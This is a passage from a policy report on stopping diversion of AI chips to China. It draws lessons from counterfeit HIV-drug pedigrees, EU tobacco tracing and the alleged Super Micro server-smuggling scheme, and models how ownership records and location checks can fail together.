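In August 2020, a customer of a pharmacy in Brawley, California, reported that a bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine made by Gilead, contained the painkiller Tylenol instead. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. More complaints followed. Several patients received Seroquel, an antipsychotic, and one who took it was unconscious for 24 hours.

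Safe Chain sold its HIV medicines with pedigrees, which listed earlier sales and often named a distributor that Gilead really did supply. Sunkara (2021), in *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara*, compared the papers for some of the suspect bottles with Gilead's own records. Sunkara, Gilead's quality director, found contradictions like these:

| Sales listed in the papers | What Gilead found |
|---|---|
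| Gilead to Drogueria Betances to Gentek to Safe Chain | Gilead had sold none of that lot to Drogueria Betances, which had never supplied Gentek |
| Gilead to Gentek to Safe Chain | Gilead had never sold Biktarvy to Gentek, and the first sale had no date |
| Gilead to AmerisourceBergen to Rapids Tex to Mr. Unlimited to Safe Chain | The papers dated Gilead's sale to January 2021, but Gilead had sold the whole lot by August 2020 |
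| Gilead to AmerisourceBergen to Amsterdam Wellness to Boulevard 9229 to Safe Chain | The papers dated the first sale to August 2019, four months before Gilead made the lot |

Software could have caught the last contradiction, a sale dated before the bottle was made. But a pharmacist had no easy way to spot most of the others. The first sale looked plausible, and only Gilead or its distributor could confirm that it had never happened.

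Suppliers bought many of the bottles on the street from people with HIV, who were often poor, homeless or addicted to drugs. The suppliers then removed the pharmacy labels. One supplier testified that he had packed bottles in boxes he found in the rubbish, including a nappy box. In other cases, someone had refilled an empty Gilead bottle with different pills and glued on a new foil seal.

The sellers then had to invent a respectable history for the medicines. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motions* (Potter, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), Gilead's lawyers quote an email in which one alleged ringleader wrote that the group had "our own custom software that produces our Pedigree". They describe at least seven short-lived suppliers, nearly all of which had abandoned their offices before investigators arrived. If one drew too much attention, the organisers allegedly replaced it.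 Pharmacies wouldn't have bought from companies like these, so the scheme needed licensed wholesalers such as Safe Chain. A pharmacist could look up Safe Chain's licence in an FDA database within seconds and find nothing wrong, much as a supplier could have confirmed that Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia partner.

Gilead (2022) counted 85,247 bottles with counterfeit papers that the distributors it sued had sold over two years. One of those distributors, Scripts Wholesale, sold 54,000 of them, according to IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023). Safe Chain, another distributor, handled more than 28,000 black-market bottles of HIV medicine between April 2020 and September 2021. It paid more than $92.8 million for them, or about $3,300 a bottle.

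Scripts argued that false papers didn't make genuine medicine counterfeit. The judge rejected this in 2023, holding that a false history made even a genuine bottle materially different from Gilead's product. Safe Chain settled with Gilead for $2.7 million in February 2024, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies—and patients*.

In October 2025, a Florida jury convicted Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, on charges including conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. That charge carries up to 15 years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*), three times the maximum for a false export declaration. In March 2026, the court sentenced Patrick Boyd to 18 years and Charles Boyd to 20, and ordered them to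 forfeit $21.85 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*). Their co-owner, Adam Brosius, had pleaded guilty and received just over eight years. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* lists the case as under appeal.

Messages and witnesses helped prosecutors show what the brothers knew. In August 2020 Charles Boyd told a supplier which sequence of companies its papers should show. Two months later, when a supplier's pedigrees were in dispute, Brosius joked to him, "just fill in whatever info you want". Safe Chain's former compliance director testified that she had repeatedly warned the brothers about their suppliers.

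Each seller supplied the whole history of its own goods, which is the weakness chip regulators most need to avoid. A seller would find it much harder to pass off a false history if a registry had both parties confirm each sale, because the registry would already hold the earlier owners' own reports.

The fraud came to light because patients noticed the wrong pills, though Gilead received only a limited number of such reports. If every bottle had contained the right medicine, the scheme might have lasted much longer. Chip regulators can't rely on similar complaints, because a smuggled chip works normally and its user in Shenzhen has no reason to complain to Nvidia.

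Europe's system would have had a better chance of catching the bottles that suppliers bought back from patients. The first pharmacy would have checked out the code, so a scan at the second would have raised an alert. Both pharmacies would have had to scan the pack, however. If each did so 90% of the time, independently, the chance of an alert would be:

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

At the September 2023 rate, it would have been only 55%. The American check on returned packs would have been less useful, because the bottle's code could be genuine.

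### Cigarettes: a scan at every warehouse

The EU's tobacco system records the journey between factory and shop that its medicine system mostly leaves out. Directive 2014/40/EU required it, and Implementing Regulation 2018/574 set out the details. It has covered cigarettes and rolling tobacco since May 2019 and other tobacco products since May 2024. It works as follows:

1. Each EU government appoints an "ID issuer" that is independent of the tobacco industry. Companies register with the issuer, which gives a code to each company, each of its sites and each cigarette-making machine.
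2. The manufacturer orders codes for its packs, stating the product, the machine and the country where it plans to sell them.
3. The manufacturer prints a code on every pack. A tamper-resistant device from an independent supplier records the printing.
4. Workers put the packs into cartons, cases and pallets, which can have their own codes. Scanning a pallet then records every pack on it.
5. Each company scans the goods when they arrive and when they leave, up to the last stop before the shop. It has 24 hours to report a movement, and from May 2028 it will have three.
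6. Independent data companies store the records, and a central database gives governments a copy.

If Irish customs officers seize cigarettes intended for Poland, they can look up the last registered warehouse that scanned them and start asking questions there. A transfer report does much the same for chips by identifying the last company that accepted them. The tobacco system also records the site and the machine. Registering sites in advance would help BIS too, because a seller could not then declare a delivery to an address that nobody had checked.

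The regulation requires codes that a counterfeiter has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing. But anyone with a camera can copy a code from a real pack, so EU law also requires security features on the packaging, some visible and some hidden. Inspectors have to examine the pack in person to check these features, whereas a landmark server can check a chip's signature from another country.

The scans also leave shipments untracked between stops. A lorry can leave a warehouse with a properly recorded load and be hundreds of kilometres off its route before anyone notices that the arrival scan is missing. An AI chip in a crate is also untracked between scans, but a landmark server can challenge a running chip at any hour. Scanning a pallet's code also doesn't show whether someone has removed a carton from the middle. A registry that accepted one code for a crate of servers would have the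 same weakness until each chip provided its own signature.

### Codentify and the question of who runs the system

The EU insisted on independent ID issuers partly because cigarette manufacturers had built their own system. Philip Morris International developed Codentify in the 2000s and licensed it to its three main international competitors in 2010. Equipment on the production line generated an encrypted 12-character code for each pack. Officials could submit the code from a suspicious pack to learn where and when the pack was made.

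The companies had a reasonable practical case because they knew their own production lines, the codes were cheap to print, and many governments had no system at all. But the industry had a poor record on smuggling. European governments had accused large manufacturers of supplying smugglers with genuine cigarettes, which gave the companies sales in markets where taxes kept legal prices high. In 2004 Philip Morris International agreed to pay the EU and several member states about $1.25 billion over 12 years and to control its distributors more closely, without admitting liability.

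The tobacco-control researchers Luk Joossens and Anna Gilmore argued in 2014 that Codentify didn't meet the standard for independent tracing. The manufacturers controlled the equipment that made the codes, so governments would have to trust them to report everything they produced. Smugglers could also copy the visible codes onto fake packs. In 2016 the companies transferred Codentify to a firm called Inexto. Critics said this didn't make the system independent, because Inexto employed people who had worked on it at Philip Morris International.

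The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products addresses this conflict of interest by barring governments from delegating their tracing duties to tobacco companies, though they may make the industry pay for the tracing. Governments adopted the protocol in 2012, and it took effect in September 2018. Each member country must control a system for tracing tobacco products, and the countries share information through a global contact point. They had five years to set up tracing for cigarettes, and many missed the deadline.

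The EU's system for tracing cigarettes is a compromise. Manufacturers still print the codes, pay for the equipment and choose the companies that store their data, but the European Commission must approve those companies. Some researchers think this leaves the industry too much influence. For medicines, European manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists jointly govern the database under government supervision. Drug companies lose sales to counterfeiters, so they usually want to find them. The arrangement has still caused disputes over who may use the data.

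An AI chipmaker's position is closer to a cigarette company's, because it gets paid for a chip that a distributor later diverts. If Nvidia alone held the tracking data for its chips, BIS would face much the same problem governments saw in Codentify. The tobacco rules suggest that the manufacturer can pay for the system without running it.

### Whether illicit trade fell

The accounting firm KPMG produces the best-known regular estimates of illicit cigarettes in Europe, relying heavily on surveys of discarded packs. It estimated that illicit cigarettes made up about 8% of EU consumption in 2020 and about 9% in 2024, so its estimates don't show a fall since tracing began.

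This is weak evidence that tracing failed. Philip Morris International pays for the studies, and tobacco companies often cite smuggling as a reason not to raise taxes. A discarded foreign pack may have been smuggled or bought on holiday. The pandemic closed borders in 2020, and countries changed their taxes during the period. More importantly, many illicit cigarettes come from secret factories or legal factories outside the EU, and the tracing system never had a record of them. Tracing could have reduced the diversion of registered packs without changing the total much.

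Results elsewhere are mixed for similar reasons. Kenya introduced pack tracing in 2013, and government figures show the illicit share falling from 15% in 2003 to 5% in 2016. But the 2003 figure predates tracing by ten years, and Kenya also tightened other controls. Brazil has monitored production at its cigarette factories since the late 2000s, yet smugglers have continued to bring in huge quantities from Paraguay.

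The evidence on medicines is no stronger. The European Commission thinks its system has made it harder for criminals to get fakes into legal pharmacies, but says it can't yet measure the effect. Before 2019, authorities didn't record cases consistently, and countries still classify them differently. Every national authority that answered the Commission's survey thought its supply chain had already been safe.

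BIS could avoid part of this problem by measuring chip diversion before any new checks begin. It could inspect a random sample of declared sites in 2027, publish the share of chips missing, and repeat this every year with the same method. Otherwise, a fall in known smuggling cases could mean either that the checks were working or that smugglers had become better at hiding.

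## How both records can fail at the same time

Inspecting a random sample of sites would also help BIS learn how often ownership reports and location checks miss the same chips. If whatever corrupts one record usually corrupts the other, using both would reveal few diversions that one alone would miss.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose transfer reports miss 30% of diversions and location checks miss 40%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past both is:

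0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

Now suppose one diversion in ten defeats both records through a single cause, such as a dishonest company that controls both. The 12% then applies only to the other nine-tenths:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12 ≈ 21%

The table gives the results for 1,000 diversions under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Diversions that get past both records |
|---|---|
| No shared cause | 120 |
| A shared cause defeats both records in 10% of diversions | 208 |
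| The same shared cause, but location checks miss only 20% of the rest | 154 |
| The same shared cause, but location checks catch all the rest | 100 |
| A shared cause in only 5% of diversions, with the original miss rates | 164 |

Halving the miss rate of location checks lowers the total slightly more than halving the shared cause does. But even perfect timing can't bring the total below 100 while the shared cause remains.

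These sums treat 30% and 40% as the miss rates for diversions that the shared cause doesn't affect. If they were overall rates, they would already include the shared failures, and the answer would be lower:

0.10 + (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 17%

BIS could look for a shared cause by taking diversions discovered another way, such as through a tip, and counting how many had passed both checks. Out of 50 cases, it should expect 6 if the records fail independently and about 10 with the shared cause. Even if the records fail independently, 10 or more would turn up about 7% of the time, so 50 cases wouldn't be enough. With 200 cases, the expected numbers are 24 and 42, which are much easier to tell apart. Collecting that many could take years, and until then BIS would have to reason about how the records might fail together.

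### What can corrupt both records

The simplest shared cause of failure is a company that files its own transfer reports and also installs the tracking software on its own servers. If the software displays whatever site the company typed in, both records just repeat the company's claim. Sellers of black-market HIV medicine had a similar advantage because they wrote the whole history of their own bottles. BIS could catch a false claim with evidence the company doesn't control, such as slow replies to an outside landmark server or a supplier's invoice for more chips than the company declared.

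Both records could also have the same gap if they relied on one chipmaker's list of public keys. If the list left out 1,000 chips, the registry would have no entries for them, the landmarks would never challenge them, and nobody would see a mismatch between the records. Honest buyers would probably expose an accidental omission quickly by complaining that they couldn't register their chips. Buyers who had arranged an omission wouldn't complain, so BIS would have to find it by comparing the list with the chip factories' own counts.

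A case in Taiwan suggests that the companies' own employees deserve some scrutiny. Prosecutors there charged employees of both Nvidia and Super Micro in August 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. They called an Nvidia manager the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the B300 chips involved. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants instead of nine and says they include the chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor. If the allegations are true, people at the chipmaker, the server maker and the distributor were all involved, and matching confirmations from the three companies would have proved very little. Some defendants also allegedly created fake websites, which could have got them past a vetting form that asks whether the customer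 has a website.

Older chips and chips that nobody enrolled may appear in neither record. An A100 can't sign a challenge, and its owner may have bought it before the registry existed. BIS could estimate how many of these chips exist by subtracting enrolled chips from the makers' past sales, though it would have to allow for scrapped ones. It would probably find an individual chip only through a search, a tip or a resale. Smugglers would have a reason to switch to unenrolled chips, so diversion of enrolled chips could fall while total diversion stayed the same.

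A compromised identity is more worrying because it can make both records agree on something false. If someone extracted a chip's key and another machine at the declared site answered with it, the reply would be fast and the ownership entry would match. The landmarks would detect the duplicate if the original chip also answered from somewhere else, but a smuggler could keep it offline. In that case, an inspector would have to examine the hardware or compare a fingerprint of the kind Tee and Happel propose. Each stolen key covers only one chip, so this is probably rare unless someone compromises the maker's system for issuing certificates.

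A host government that tolerates diversion can turn inspectors away, accept false customs papers and vouch for an owner who says that unresponsive chips are in storage, though it can't make a chip in Shenzhen respond any faster to a landmark in Singapore. BIS might notice that inspections in one country kept falling through, or that the country's import figures didn't match its neighbours' export figures. Neither would prove official involvement, since understaffed customs offices also produce bad records.

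Both records can also be accurate while the owner rents the chips' computing power to a barred user, such as a Chinese developer whose use needs a licence that nobody obtained. Only rental contracts, payments, login records or an employee who knew about the customer would reveal the arrangement.

### The Super Micro indictment

The most detailed public account of separate checks failing together comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed on 19 March 2026. It charges three men connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was also a board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges, and the account below consists of allegations.

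The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian business, "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro, which often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

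Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice summary. Press accounts often give that figure as the value of the technology smuggled, but prosecutors valued the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. If a server costs about $50,000 for each chip in it, that is around 10,000 chips in a few weeks.

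The sales needed Super Micro's internal approval, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team held shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

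CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* also quotes the indictment's allegations that the defendants exchanged draft answers to awkward questions over encrypted messaging apps and pressured compliance staff to authorise shipments. The indictment further alleges that by the last quarter of fiscal 2024, Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer, bringing in about $99.7 million that quarter. A compliance officer would have found it hard to refuse a customer of that size, especially with a Super Micro founder asking for approval.

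Prosecutors allege that the defendants also controlled what the auditors saw by staging the replica servers, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that one auditor was allegedly away at entertainment paid for by Company-1 while Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers. Some replicas from an August 2025 company audit were allegedly reused for a Commerce Department inspection in December.

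In their summary, prosecutors don't say whether the serial-number stickers in the hair-dryer episode came off the real servers or were copies. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the December staging, which surveillance cameras recorded being prepared, an attempt to pass the inspection, but doesn't say whether it worked.

The table asks what would have happened if auditors had required every chip to sign a new random challenge.

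| Alleged deception | Would signed chip identities have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Replica servers with convincing serial numbers | Yes, because a machine that doesn't work can't sign |
| Photographs and videos sent to an absent auditor | Yes, if the auditor had to collect signatures as well |
| Real servers repacked and sent to China | Not in transit, but the chips could not have signed at the warehouse afterwards |
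| False leases for data-centre space | Not directly, though chips that never came online there would have raised doubts |
| False records naming Company-1 as the end user | No, because a signature doesn't identify the customer |
| Pressure on compliance staff to release shipments | No, because a manager can overrule the staff whatever the evidence |

Routine pings would have been less useful than signatures collected at the warehouse, because the servers were supposedly in storage and nobody would have expected their chips to respond. A rule requiring installation within 90 days of sale would have triggered queries between late July and mid-August about the spring shipments. The servers would already have been in China by then, but BIS would have had a reason to visit about four months earlier than it did.

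Testing a few servers at the warehouse could have been enough to find a replica. Even if half the servers were genuine, switching on five picked at random would have given about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

A warehouse may not have enough power to run an AI server, so the inspector might have had to take the chosen ones elsewhere.

*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the case as evidence against leaving enforcement to companies. That seems largely right, although Super Micro's compliance team noticed something and put shipments on hold. According to prosecutors, the weak point was that executives who wanted the sales could get the holds lifted. Sending audit results to BIS and the company at the same time would make that harder.

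Super Micro's board had commissioned an earlier investigation in 2024, after Ernst & Young resigned as the company's auditor. That investigation examined 11 export transactions and also found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. Those 11 may not have included any sales to Company-1, so the finding could have been correct and still have given the board little information about the alleged scheme.

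Company-1 has still not been officially identified, but in May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Quartz (2026) noted that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). OBON has said it created Siam AI, a company at the centre of Thailand's plans for a national AI cloud. Governments may be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into companies they have championed, though OBON's link to Siam AI isn't evidence that Thai officials knew of any diversion.

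Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. His plea doesn't prove the case against the others.

Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. The court postponed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Super Micro, which is not a defendant,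 said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

### Evidence that smugglers find harder to control

A third source of evidence helps most if the people who corrupted the first two records can't corrupt it as well. Suppose inspections expose a quarter of the diversions that both records miss. In the earlier example, the number that stay hidden falls from 208 to 156. But if whoever caused the 100 shared failures can fool the inspectors too, the inspections work only on the other 108:

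100 + 0.75 × 108 = 181

Unannounced inspections give the owner less time to prepare a warehouse, but they might not have been enough at Company-1, which allegedly still had replicas from the August audit. The owner also shouldn't choose, pay or entertain the inspectors. Even honest and thorough inspectors would have trouble spotting a barred customer who used the chips remotely from another country.

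Customs data may not be independent of transfer reports, because the same exporter may supply both. In the Texas smuggling case, Alan Hao Hsu went to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect a shipment of chips. Covering Katy News reports that he then sent shipping papers describing the chips as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without a licence. A customs database that relied on those papers would have repeated the false description. Comparing records from two countries is more useful, because a smuggler then has to deceive both customs services. Malaysian import records, for example, showed Megaspeed receiving chips months after Nvidia said it had banned sales to the company.

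Payment records come from banks, which have no reason to support a smuggler's false story and risk heavy penalties if they do. The $2.5 billion that Company-1 allegedly paid for servers passed through financial institutions in New York, where American investigators can subpoena the records. Bank records could also reveal a rental to a barred user, which a location check and an honest transfer report would both miss. But a careful customer can pay through a company in a third country, so investigators may have to trace the money through several accounts.

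Electricity use is a good test of whether a buyer could be running what it bought. At $50,000 a chip, Company-1's purchases come to about 50,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need:

50,000 × 1.5 = 75,000 kilowatts, or 75 megawatts

A site needs a large grid connection to draw that much power, so an auditor who doubted the leases could have asked the local power company whether one existed. Power readings might also lead investigators to a large cluster of old or unenrolled chips that appeared in neither record. They are much less useful for a few servers in an office building, or for chips that are supposedly in storage. They can't expose an illegal rental, because the chips use the same power whoever the customer is.

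Informants can know about all of these problems, including a false customer, a copied key or a friendly auditor. Large schemes also give them more chances to come forward. If 20 people know about a diversion and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Raising each person's chance to 5% would bring the total to 64%. The chances aren't independent, because colleagues share a boss and a fear of losing their jobs. Some tips will come from competitors or people with a grudge, so BIS would still need documents or hardware to confirm them.

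### Rewards under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

A bill in Congress would make it more attractive to come forward. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version on 20 May 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, published by Senator Rounds's office. The bill's rewards range from 10% to 30% of the fines collected, as Grunewald and Fist had recommended.

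BIS would have to create a secure public website for reports, protect informants from retaliation and keep their identities confidential. A fund financed by export-control fines would pay the rewards and the programme's running costs. To qualify for a reward, a person would have to volunteer original information that led to a penalty. Senator Warner's office (2026) lists exceptions for known terrorists and criminals, and for some federal employees.

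An informant could receive between $25.2 million and $75.6 million from a fine like the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials. But the reward is a percentage of what the government collects, so a person who exposes a shell company may get nothing if it closes before paying. The bill therefore gives an employee of a large server maker a much stronger financial reason to speak than a driver for a short-lived distributor, even though the driver may know where the crates went.

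A reward would probably have appealed to compliance staff like those at Super Micro, who had doubts about a customer and allegedly faced pressure to approve its shipments. A warehouse worker in Thailand or Malaysia would have more reason to stay quiet because they have less legal protection.

Representative Thomas Kean introduced the House's own version. On 11 June 2026, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate's bill as pending in the House. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then has to start again.
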